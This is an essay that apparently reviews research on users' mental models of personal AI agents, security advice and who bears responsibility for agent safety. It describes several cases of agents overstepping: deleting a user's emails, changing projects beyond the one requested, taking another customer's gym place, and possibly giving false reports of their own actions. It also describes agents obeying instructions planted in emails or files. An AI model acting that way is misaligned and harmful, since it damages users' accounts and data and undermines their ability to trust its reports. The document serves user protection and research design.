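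In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether explaining a system helps people control it. They built an internet radio service that learned its listener's taste, and 62 people used it over five days. Listeners could correct its choices by rating songs or setting rules, such as never playing music from the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the software worked, such as how it determined that two artists were similar.

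People who had the extra lesson were better at working out which action would produce a particular result, both on the first day and at the end. People learned much less from using the radio, and neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. However, the group without the extra lesson became more confident in their explanation of the system. Their rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the other group's 5.3.

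A more accurate model did not make people significantly more satisfied with the music. But those whose models improved most during the study were more likely to say that correcting the radio had been worth the effort. The relationship was weak, with improvement explaining about 7% of the variation in their answers.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in completeness and accuracy. Explanations that covered more of the system seemed to help people understand it. People trusted an explanation less when it covered a lot but heavily simplified the software's reasoning. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a sheet listing everything it used.

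*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a study of a word-guessing game, also found that players who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities. They may have won more because they understood the partner, or understood it better because they kept winning.

This research studied music and games, where mistakes are easy to notice. A listener recognises a bad song within seconds and can correct the radio, but an agent's user may not notice an overly broad permission for months. Users of personal agents therefore get less of the feedback that might correct a wrong idea of how the agent works.

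### What people believe about agents

Even people who work with agents every day understand mainly what they can see. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. In the interviews, almost half described partial understanding or none. They could follow the agent's output and the changes it made, but were less sure how it decided when to ask for permission or how it used their data.

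People usually don't see an agent's unused permissions or any instructions hidden in what it reads. If they learn mainly from what they can see, they will learn from months of good results that the agent is competent, but not what else it could do with their accounts.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 experienced users, who filled gaps in their knowledge with guesses. Some wrongly believed that agents could collect internal company files from their laptops. One considered the risk that an attacker could take control of the browser and send email from the user's account. Fourteen of the 15 were men and most had a postgraduate degree, so the interviews are weak evidence about the general public.

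People also use a product's popularity to judge its safety. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 users of AI tools in general, not specifically agents. Fourteen chose a tool mainly for its popularity, and ten of them took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. One felt fairly safe with the big tools because if something went wrong, "everybody else will have a problem, too."

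That is reasonable for faults that affect everyone, because the provider will probably hear about them quickly and fix them. It is less reassuring about planted instructions, because a popular agent gives criminals more targets, and an email that fools the agent in a few hundred mailboxes may draw too few complaints for anyone to notice a pattern.

Cao and colleagues also cite research in which people overestimated their protection. For instance, people who used ChatGPT for mental health support assumed that it followed HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users of personal agents may similarly assume that the software would refuse to send a passport scan to a stranger.

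In the study of manipulated agents, 97.0% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI to do tasks correctly, and 75.3% felt confident that they could spot problems, but few then noticed an attack. Li and colleagues argue that delegating a task changes the question people ask from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" People who have given an agent a job are waiting for the result, so they lack the reason for suspicion that an unexpected email provides. This explanation fits participants' comments that they were concentrating on the task, although the study didn't compare people who delegated with people who hadn't.

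### Five pictures and four cases

Five pictures of an agent are worth comparing: a source of answers to check, a companion, a capable intern, software that holds keys to the user's accounts, and a reader that may take orders from anything it reads. A useful picture should lead people to do the following in four common situations:

- Connecting an inbox: grant only the access the job needs, and remove it afterwards.
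- Opening a stranger's file: let the agent read it without also being able to reach private data, send messages or pay.
- Approving a payment: check the seller, dates, total price and cancellation terms before agreeing.
- Finding that the agent did more than asked: stop it, remove the access it used, and check the affected accounts directly.

People who think of an agent as a source of answers will probably connect their inbox to it to get better answers. Their habit of checking facts helps when the agent makes a payment, provided they check before it pays. The habit helps much less when the agent summarizes a stranger's file, because the summary can be accurate while an instruction hidden in the file makes the agent do something else. In the study of manipulated agents, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI's output, but few noticed anything wrong.

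The companion picture is probably the worst for supervising an agent that handles email. Research that Li and colleagues cite suggests that a conversational style leads people to see human qualities in software and apply social rules of trust to it. Someone who trusts an agent this way may share a mailbox freely, rely on the agent to mention anything odd in a file, and find it awkward to refuse a request. They may guard their money somewhat better, since most people wouldn't give a friend their bank password.

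Someone who thinks of an agent as an intern would naturally start it on a small task, give it more access after good work, and do a final check before anything important. If the agent oversteps, they would probably tell it to stop, explain the mistake and give clearer instructions, as a manager would with an intern.

Someone who thinks of an agent as software with keys will ask which accounts it can open and for how long. Many practitioners behave this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. More than half (58.9%) would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information.

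The keys picture also makes some overreach easier to predict. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change only one project, but it changed others too. A user who thought about access first would have expected the agent to be able to do this, and might have given it access to only the one project. The picture still gives people little reason to worry about a file from a stranger, or to check that a flight is on the right day once they have allowed payments.

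Thinking of an agent as a reader that may obey instructions in what it reads is most useful when the agent opens files from strangers. It also shows why a mailbox is risky, since anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. When a payment request appears, it may also prompt the user to ask where the seller and the amount came from. This picture is less useful for ordinary mistakes. When an agent deleted Summer Yue's emails, nobody had planted an instruction, so looking for an attacker would have wasted time.

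The table summarises what someone who pictures an agent in each way would probably do. E marks cells with some evidence, meaning a study or documented case shows people acting this way or shows that the action helps. I marks cells based on inference alone.

| Picture | Connecting an inbox | Opening a stranger's file | Approving a payment | Agent did more than asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Connects it to get better answers (I) | Checks the summary but misses hidden instructions (E) | Checks the facts, perhaps after paying (I) | Checks the agent's report but leaves its access alone (I) |
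| Companion | Shares it as if with a friend (I) | Relies on the agent to mention anything odd (I) | Finds it awkward to refuse (I) | Forgives it or asks for an explanation (I) |
| Capable intern | Starts small, then gives more access (E) | Hands it over and reviews the result (I) | Gives the final approval (I) | Tells it to stop or put things right (E) |
| Software with keys | Prefers read-only, limited access (E) | Limits what the agent can reach, but sees no danger in the file (I) | Sets a spending limit but may not check the dates (I) | Removes its access (I) |
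| Reader that may take orders | Refuses to let it send, because any sender could instruct it (I) | Disconnects private accounts first (I) | Checks where the seller and amount came from (E) | Looks for a planted instruction (I) |

Only five of the 20 cells have any supporting evidence. The two intern cells rely on the incidents described earlier. Yue used a test inbox before connecting her main one, and later told her agent to stop. Andrew asked his agent to put the other gym customer back on the waiting list. The cell on checking where a payment came from relies on the test of approval prompts, in which people approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the agent's earlier steps. None of these sources recorded which picture people had in mind, so even the cells marked E involve some inference.

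### How well the intern picture works

The comparison of an agent to an intern is familiar, and BSI, a government agency, has used it on its podcast. The episode opens with the hosts joking about hiring an intern. Hardy Röde says he would introduce one gently, and wouldn't let them interview the chancellor on their first day or put unchecked research on air. Later, his co-host says that an agent is like an intern, not a trained employee, so somebody should look over the work at the end. Bechtloff agrees, but calls it a very capable intern.

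The intern comparison works quite well as a short introduction. People already know that a bright intern can make basic mistakes and that whoever set the task has to answer for the result. A sensible manager would give a new intern a separate work account instead of sharing their own password, which is similar to the advice about using a second mailbox. The comparison makes graded trust and review easy to remember, though the podcast doesn't test whether it changes what listeners do.

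Picturing an agent as an intern works badly for messages from strangers. Suppose a hotel sends an intern a letter asking for the boss's passport number. The intern might fall for a scam and send it, but most interns would know that the hotel isn't their boss, and might ask before sending anything private. An agent can mistake the letter for its user's own instructions. Someone who pictures it as an intern has no reason to expect that mistake, or to keep strangers' messages away from the agent to prevent it.

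Another difference is how quickly a supervisor can stop the work. An intern could also delete 200 emails, but would probably stop when the boss told them to. Yue had to run to another computer to stop her agent. An agent can also work overnight, so a review "at the end" may come hours after the damage.

Picturing an agent as an intern can also lead people to rely too much on a good track record. An intern who sorts a test inbox carefully for several weeks will probably take the same care with the real one, but Yue's agent didn't. An agent may also change suddenly, in a way an intern wouldn't, when its provider replaces the model or adds new abilities.

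Finally, an intern who makes a serious mistake will be embarrassed and may miss out on a reference or a permanent job. An agent faces none of these consequences, so telling it off achieves no more than giving it a new instruction.

It would be simpler to teach people directly that an agent works at enormous speed, forgets what it was told and may obey instructions written by any stranger. Advice could instead keep the picture of an intern and add these facts as exceptions, but people would then have to remember the exceptions, which matter more for safety than the word "intern".

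### Whether scepticism is enough

Advice could simply tell people to be sceptical, without giving them a picture of the agent. The study of manipulated agents gives this some support. Participants who had little trust in the AI's correctness during a task noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more.

But noticing something strange would also make a person trust the agent less, so the lower trust may have resulted from spotting the attack. Trust measured before the tasks is better evidence, but those findings conflict. Li and colleagues report that the 85 people who noticed an attack began with slightly lower average trust than the rest, 3.68 against 3.96 out of 5. Yet when they split participants into low and high initial trust, both groups noticed attacks at almost the same rate, 8.2% and 8.3% respectively.

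General awareness of danger didn't seem to help much either. Participants thought an attack would be most serious when writing a medical report, rating it 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in that task. People who had had a bad experience with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, did better, noticing 9.5% of attacks compared with 5.0% for people who hadn't. They may have learned from a past failure where to look, but this is also a correlation.

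Sceptical people still need to know what to be sceptical about. Someone who doubts every price the agent quotes may never ask why it wants to email a passport scan to a hotel. Vague suspicion could also lead people to refuse useful requests, which would make the agent pointless without necessarily making it safer.

### The smallest useful set of beliefs

Three beliefs seem to be enough for the four cases:

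| Belief | What it leads the user to do | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do anything its access allows, whatever the user asked for | Give it less access, and remove access after a mistake | The user connects everything, then responds to overreach with another instruction |
| An agent may follow instructions in anything it reads | Keep strangers' content away from private data and from the power to send or pay | The user opens a stranger's file with the whole mailbox connected |
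| An agent can be wrong, even about what it has done | Check important details before approving, and check the account itself afterwards | The user approves a flight on the wrong date or believes a false report |

The belief about access comes from picturing an agent as a holder of keys, the belief about instructions from picturing it as a reader, and the belief about mistakes from picturing it as a source of answers. The public already hears the belief about mistakes constantly in advice on chatbots, so new advice would mainly have to extend it to actions and add the other two beliefs.

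People are also least likely to learn those two for themselves, because an unused permission or a hidden instruction may never become obvious, as a wrong date eventually does. Someone who has had a personal agent for months could easily grow more confident without understanding it any better, as happened in the radio study.

It's hard to cut the list further. Someone who understood only the risk of broad access might limit what the agent can spend, but would have no particular reason to check the dates after allowing a €640 fare. If they worried only about mistakes, they might check the fare carefully and still leave the mailbox connected while the agent reads a stranger's file.

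Good candidates for a fourth belief are that agents are fast, that they can't be held to account, and that everything they read goes to their provider. Speed is a strong reason to check before the agent acts, but users who check important details before approving already do that. Accountability affects who is liable for a mistake more than what the user should do about a file or a payment. The first three beliefs don't cover privacy from the provider, since someone could hold them all and still not realise that connecting a mailbox shares its contents with a company. Advice on whether to use an agent at all should cover this separately.

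The word "may" matters in the belief about instructions, because current agents resist nearly all the planted instructions in companies' tests. A user who has heard that agents obey every email will soon see evidence that this is wrong. In the smaller music study, people distrusted explanations that oversimplified the reasoning, and users might likewise stop believing an exaggerated warning. It would be more accurate to tell them that the attack rarely works, but that they probably wouldn't notice if it did.

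People also need to hold the beliefs firmly enough to act on them. If the correlation that Wash and Rader found in 2015 reflects a real effect, a slogan will do little if people only half believe it. A concrete example might make the beliefs more convincing. Advice could explain how a harmless-looking hotel email leads an agent to the user's passport number, then show which permission to switch off.

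### An experiment to test the beliefs

A good test would randomly assign people to one of three short guides of the same length. The first would give ordinary chatbot advice about checking answers and keeping secrets out of messages. The second would describe the agent as a capable intern. The third would explain the three beliefs, with an example and an action for each.

Participants would then use a realistic agent with a fictional mailbox for two weeks. They would have a small budget that they could keep if they didn't lose it, which would give them a reason to care about a wrong booking. Most files and requests would be harmless. The four cases would each appear only once or twice, some after many days without a problem, so the experiment could also test whether people remembered the advice once they were used to the agent.

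Researchers should record what people do, because people who can repeat a belief may not act on it. For the inbox, they would measure how much access people granted and whether they removed it. For the stranger's file, they would check whether people disconnected private accounts before opening it. They would also count how many participants caught a wrong date before paying, and how many removed the agent's access after it overstepped. They would treat refusals of legitimate requests as a drawback. They should ask about participants' beliefs last, so that the questions don't give away the purpose of the study.

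The experiment would need about 150 people in each group. If 25% of one group took the right action in a particular case and 40% of another did, a study of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To test whether all three beliefs are necessary, researchers could add three groups, each given a guide that leaves out a different belief.

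The intern guide and the three-belief guide should do about equally well on the payment, since both encourage people to check before approving. They should differ most on the stranger's file. If the intern group handled the file just as well, the intern picture would be better for public advice because it is shorter and more familiar. If the three-belief group refused legitimate requests as often as dangerous ones, the guide would only have made people nervous. If people learned the beliefs but still granted too much access, researchers should check next whether the product's controls were too hard to find or use.

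## Whether safety advice changes behaviour, and who should carry the burden

A guide could explain all three beliefs in plain words and still have little effect on what readers do, because they would have to find the right settings, change them and keep checking what the agent does. Research on older security advice suggests that clearer wording helps, but people also need less advice and a good reason to think that following it is worth the effort.

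### When ignoring advice is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Everyone who follows a tip spends time on it, often every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. For users as a whole, a tip is worthwhile only if:

**cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm**

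This is the rule for checking a booking before the agent pays, applied to a whole population. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so even a tip that stopped every attack would have to take less than a second a day to save users time overall.

Herley's best-known example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average was 2.22 minutes per user. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Victims could also lose money, but he put US phishing losses at 33 cents a year per person online, and banks usually covered them. US rules capped a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer at $50 if they reported it within two days, even if they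 had kept their PIN with their card.

He blames this partly on advice-givers who justify their tips by the worst case, when most users experience much milder harm. For example, he found no evidence that a browser's warning about a website's security certificate had ever saved anyone from harm. His remedy is to measure how often each harm happens, retire outdated tips and rank the rest. He adds that he isn't encouraging people to ignore security advice.

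Herley's argument is weaker for agents in some respects. A bank may not refund a payment that the user's own agent made, and a user can't take back a home address once a stranger has it. Herley also counts costs and benefits only for users, which leaves out people like the gym customer who lost a place to someone else's agent. Nobody has a good estimate of how many agent users are harmed each year, so the calculation can't yet show which advice is worthwhile.

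Comparing one tip with another can still help. With the same 1% risk and ten-hour clean-up, changing a setting once might take two minutes and halve the risk, which would save the average user three minutes in the first year. Reading one detailed approval prompt a day would take more than three hours a year, at the 33 seconds people typically took in the experiment on prompts. This makes sense only if the prompts protect something, such as an £800 booking, that is worth far more than the average user's six minutes of expected clean-up.

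### Too much advice and no order

In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) examined the advice people find when they look for help. In 2017 they collected web pages by running searches that ordinary users had suggested and by asking experts and librarians for recommendations. The 614 documents aimed at individuals contained 374 different pieces of advice. They then asked 1,586 US users how easy the advice would be to follow, and 41 security professionals whether it would work.

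Most of the tips were rated well individually, but it was hard to choose between them. The experts considered 89% of them effective, and users gave only 49 the worst possible rating for confidence, time, disruption or difficulty. However, the experts placed 118 tips among the top five things they would recommend, users placed 146 among their top three, and the two groups' priorities hardly matched. The US government alone offered 205 different tips.

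The figure of 118 probably exaggerates the disagreement, because each expert rated only 38 tips on average and didn't see the full list. A panel that had to agree on five tips could probably do so. But readers don't have such a panel, and individual experts can be out of date. All three experts who rated the advice to change passwords only after a compromise called it harmful, although the US standards agency NIST had already adopted it.

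Clearer writing would help too. On most topics, including passwords, the average document scored below 50% on a reading comprehension test. Still, Redmiles and colleagues consider the lack of priorities a bigger obstacle than the wording. In *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, Redmiles adds that sorting through hundreds of tips most burdens people with the fewest resources.

Advice on agents could easily make this worse. If public bodies add ten tips about permissions and keep telling people to look for spelling mistakes in scam emails, readers will have more to do and no better idea of where to start.

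### What security training achieves

Employers can require training, so employees don't have to seek out advice themselves. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed one of the strongest tests of whether such training works. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, then sent them ten different fake phishing emails over eight months. Employees who clicked on a link saw a lesson, or an error page if they were in the untrained group.

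Training reduced the share of people who clicked on a phishing email by only about two percentage points. Which email they received mattered far more, since some fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful than other users.

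*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from 20 companies in one European group, with just over 1,300 employees. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. Successful attacks halved within six months.

Compulsory lessons may well work better than ones people can close after ten seconds. But the companies trained everyone, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. They also used 31 different emails, with success rates from zero to 36%, so part of the fall could have come from sending less convincing ones.

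Training can even backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 fake phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. It estimates that clicking on one email and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. People who engaged with the lesson were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, perhaps because they had clicked and nothing bad had happened.

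The effect largely disappeared when the lesson dealt with the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, or told people clearly how to report an email. However, the university didn't assign people to the lessons at random, so these estimates rely on statistical adjustments.

This evidence makes it unlikely that a short course would teach many people to spot a manipulated agent, which is harder than spotting a suspicious email. The evidence is less discouraging for advice about settings, because a person needs to switch off an agent's permission to send email only once but has to recognise phishing every time it arrives.

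### Why reported caution is not changed behaviour

Li and colleagues propose a more realistic lesson, a "security flight simulator" in which people practise with a manipulated agent without risking their own accounts. Their experiment with 303 people was an early version of this. Among participants who noticed an attack and had received either repeated reminders or alerts that interrupted them, over 90% said afterwards that they would be more cautious with agents.

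That figure comes from a small, favourable group. Only 85 participants noticed an attack, and the figure excludes those among them who had seen just the initial disclaimer. It also excludes the 218 participants who noticed nothing, though they most needed the lesson.

The participants also described an intention minutes after the experiment, when the attack was fresh in their minds and the cautious answer probably sounded right. The researchers didn't check later whether anyone had disconnected a mailbox or refused a suspicious request.

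What people say about their own care was a poor guide in the same study. Participants who said beforehand that they often checked AI's work noticed 8.26% of attacks, and those who said they checked less often noticed 8.22%. (The people who noticed an attack had rated their own vigilance slightly higher on average, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.)

Someone can also become more cautious in a way that doesn't help. They might hesitate over every approval prompt for a week and then go back to approving them all, or stop asking the agent for restaurant suggestions while leaving it connected to their email. To show that practice changes behaviour, researchers would have to compare the permissions people give their agents weeks after practising with those given by people who hadn't practised.

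### Asking AI for advice

People can now ask AI about security instead of searching for a government web page. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, found 14,727 prompts about security and privacy among 1.7 million that people had written to chatbots. That is less than 1%, and the figure doesn't measure how many people rely on AI instead of other sources.

AI could partly solve the problem of prioritising safety advice. A leaflet has to cover everyone, but a person can tell a chatbot which agent they use and what they want it to do, then ask which setting to change first. This would also take less effort than reading ten general tips.

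AI models usually give good answers to questions about online safety. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts, such as how to recover an account or whether an email was a scam. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, and another AI model used it to mark 40,500 answers. The average score was 82%.

The paper's summary says that one answer in ten scored below 65%, and describes these answers as potentially problematic or even harmful. The detailed results put the share higher, at 14%, ranging from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

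Answers also lost marks for leaving things out or burying the main point, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the advice was dangerous. But some of the mistakes were serious. Most models explained how to remove spyware without warning that an abusive partner might become violent when it stopped working. Models also failed to mention that copying a file into an encrypted vault leaves the original in place, so a user could wrongly believe the file was safe.

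Kim and colleagues found an even wider gap between models. GPT 5.5 gave a good enough answer to 98% of the test prompts, compared with 47% for Llama 4. The commercial models sometimes contradicted themselves when asked the same question again. Someone who gets an unexpected answer can therefore check it by asking again in a new chat, although two matching answers can both be wrong.

These tests are weak evidence of how well AI advises people on agents. The Reddit posts date from 2021 to 2024, before most people could connect an agent to their email. Newer models have come out since, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found that newer versions of the same model mostly scored within three percentage points of older ones, so upgrading may not make much difference.

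People should be especially careful when asking an agent about its own permissions. It may describe an old version of the settings menu, or a planted instruction may cause it to give a misleading answer. It is safer to ask the agent where to find a setting and then check the setting directly.

### The dispute over responsibility

One view is that providers should carry most of the burden. After reading Herley's paper, Platt (*Don't Get Me Started*, 2011) told his fellow software developers that they were at fault when users ignored security instructions, because they should have expected this. The case is stronger for agents, since a user can't see hidden text or write a narrower Gmail permission. A provider can change a default once for millions of people, who would otherwise each have to find the setting. On this view, providers should supply safe defaults, narrow permissions and ways to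 undo mistakes, and should pay when these fail.

Liability matters because competition alone may not make agents safe. Cao and colleagues interviewed users of AI tools and found that security and privacy information rarely influenced which tool they chose, partly because they didn't find it complete or believable. A provider that spends heavily on safer permissions may therefore gain few customers. Banks that have to cover fraud, by contrast, save money whenever they prevent it.

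The opposing view is that users must keep some control because only they know what they want. A provider can't know whether someone would welcome a $25 lounge pass, or whether they mind a hotel having their passport number. Redmiles and colleagues note that removing users from security decisions has proved difficult, if not impossible. Li and colleagues argue that no technical safeguard is fully reliable, so the user is often the last line of defence. A provider that made every decision would also have to learn a lot about its users, and might choose what suits its own business.

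Supporters of provider responsibility can reply that knowing what you want is different from noticing that something has gone wrong. A user can decide once that an agent must never give out their address, and the software can enforce that decision from then on. Users can stay in charge this way without catching hidden attacks, which very few people in the experiments could do.

The best counterargument is that people can't state all their wishes in advance, so software has to infer them, and the model that predicted people's data-sharing choices did so poorly for payment details. If strict defaults keep blocking what people want, people may switch the defaults off or choose "always allow".

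Full liability would also be hard to apply to ordinary mistakes. A bank can often establish that a customer didn't authorise a transfer, but if an agent books the wrong week, the provider may not be able to tell whether the agent misread the request or the user changed their mind. A clear record of what the user asked for and approved would settle many of these cases, though not those where the request was vague.

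Both sides are right about different decisions. Almost nobody wants an agent to send their passport number to a criminal, so a provider can prevent that without asking users what they prefer, and should be responsible if it fails to do so. Whether a particular flight is worth €640 is for the user to decide. Since people do poorly when they have to stay alert, providers should handle any protection that would otherwise need constant attention, leaving users with a few decisions that depend on what they want.

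| Protective step | Who can carry it out | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Make read-only access the default for a new mailbox | Provider | Nothing, unless a task needs more |
| Stop text in an email from triggering actions | Provider | Nothing |
| Delay outgoing messages and keep deleted ones for a month | Provider and email service | Looking in time to undo a mistake |
| End connections that nobody has used recently | Provider or email service | Reconnecting now and then |
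| Refund payments the user didn't authorise | Provider or payment company, under rules set by lawmakers | Making a claim |
| Publish a short, ranked list of tips and retire old ones | Public bodies | A few minutes' reading |
| Choose which mailbox to connect | User | One decision |
| Rule out actions they never want | User, if the product has the setting | One decision for each kind of action |
| Decide whether to send this message or pay for this booking | User | Attention every time |

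The bottom row is the most demanding, so a good product would keep it for actions that are hard to undo.

### Rewriting a chatbot tip for email

Anyone who connects a mailbox breaks CISA's rule about sharing only what you would post on social media. A replacement could read as follows, in 76 words:

> An agent can read your whole mailbox, and a stranger's email can trick it.
>
> 1. Connect a secondary email account if it will do the job.
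> 2. Choose read-only access. If that isn't offered, block everything except reading, or make the agent ask first.
> 3. Before you approve a message, check the recipient, the attachments and what it reveals.
> 4. Disconnect the account when the job is finished.
> 5. If something goes wrong, disconnect the agent, then check your mailbox yourself.

The opening sentence gives the reason for the steps that follow. Without it, readers might skip a step that seems fussy, or not know what to do when a new product names its settings differently.

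The secondary account comes first because it protects the main mailbox even if the agent misbehaves. The condition "if it will do the job" keeps the tip usable for people who want help with the email they already have.

The second step limits what a misled agent can do, and includes alternatives for Gmail users whose agent's connection lets it write as well as read. The phrase "everything except reading" is short and covers filters and forwarding as well as sending and deleting. Having the agent ask first is listed last because it relies on the user's attention, which makes it the weakest option.

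The third step lists three things to check because "review carefully" doesn't tell people where to look. A reader can check all three on a phone without technical knowledge.

The fourth step is for people who would otherwise forget about the connection. People who use the agent every day won't follow it, so the limits in the second step matter more for them.

The last step is to disconnect the agent before investigating, because it may keep working while its user reviews the damage. The user then checks the mailbox personally, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

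The tip leaves out a lot, including passwords, the provider's use of the data, and how to recognise a planted instruction. Passwords and data use deserve their own advice, and readers can't recognise planted instructions that they can't see. Adding everything that might help would recreate the list of 374.

By Herley's reasoning, the tip should also prevent enough harm to justify the effort it takes. If the settings take five minutes a year and halve the risk of a ten-hour clean-up, they save time overall only if more than one user in 60 would otherwise face such a clean-up each year. The threshold is lower if the user could also lose money or expose someone else's private messages. Providers could lower it further by making read-only access the default and ending unused connections automatically. Public bodies could then cut the second step to a few words and drop the fourth.
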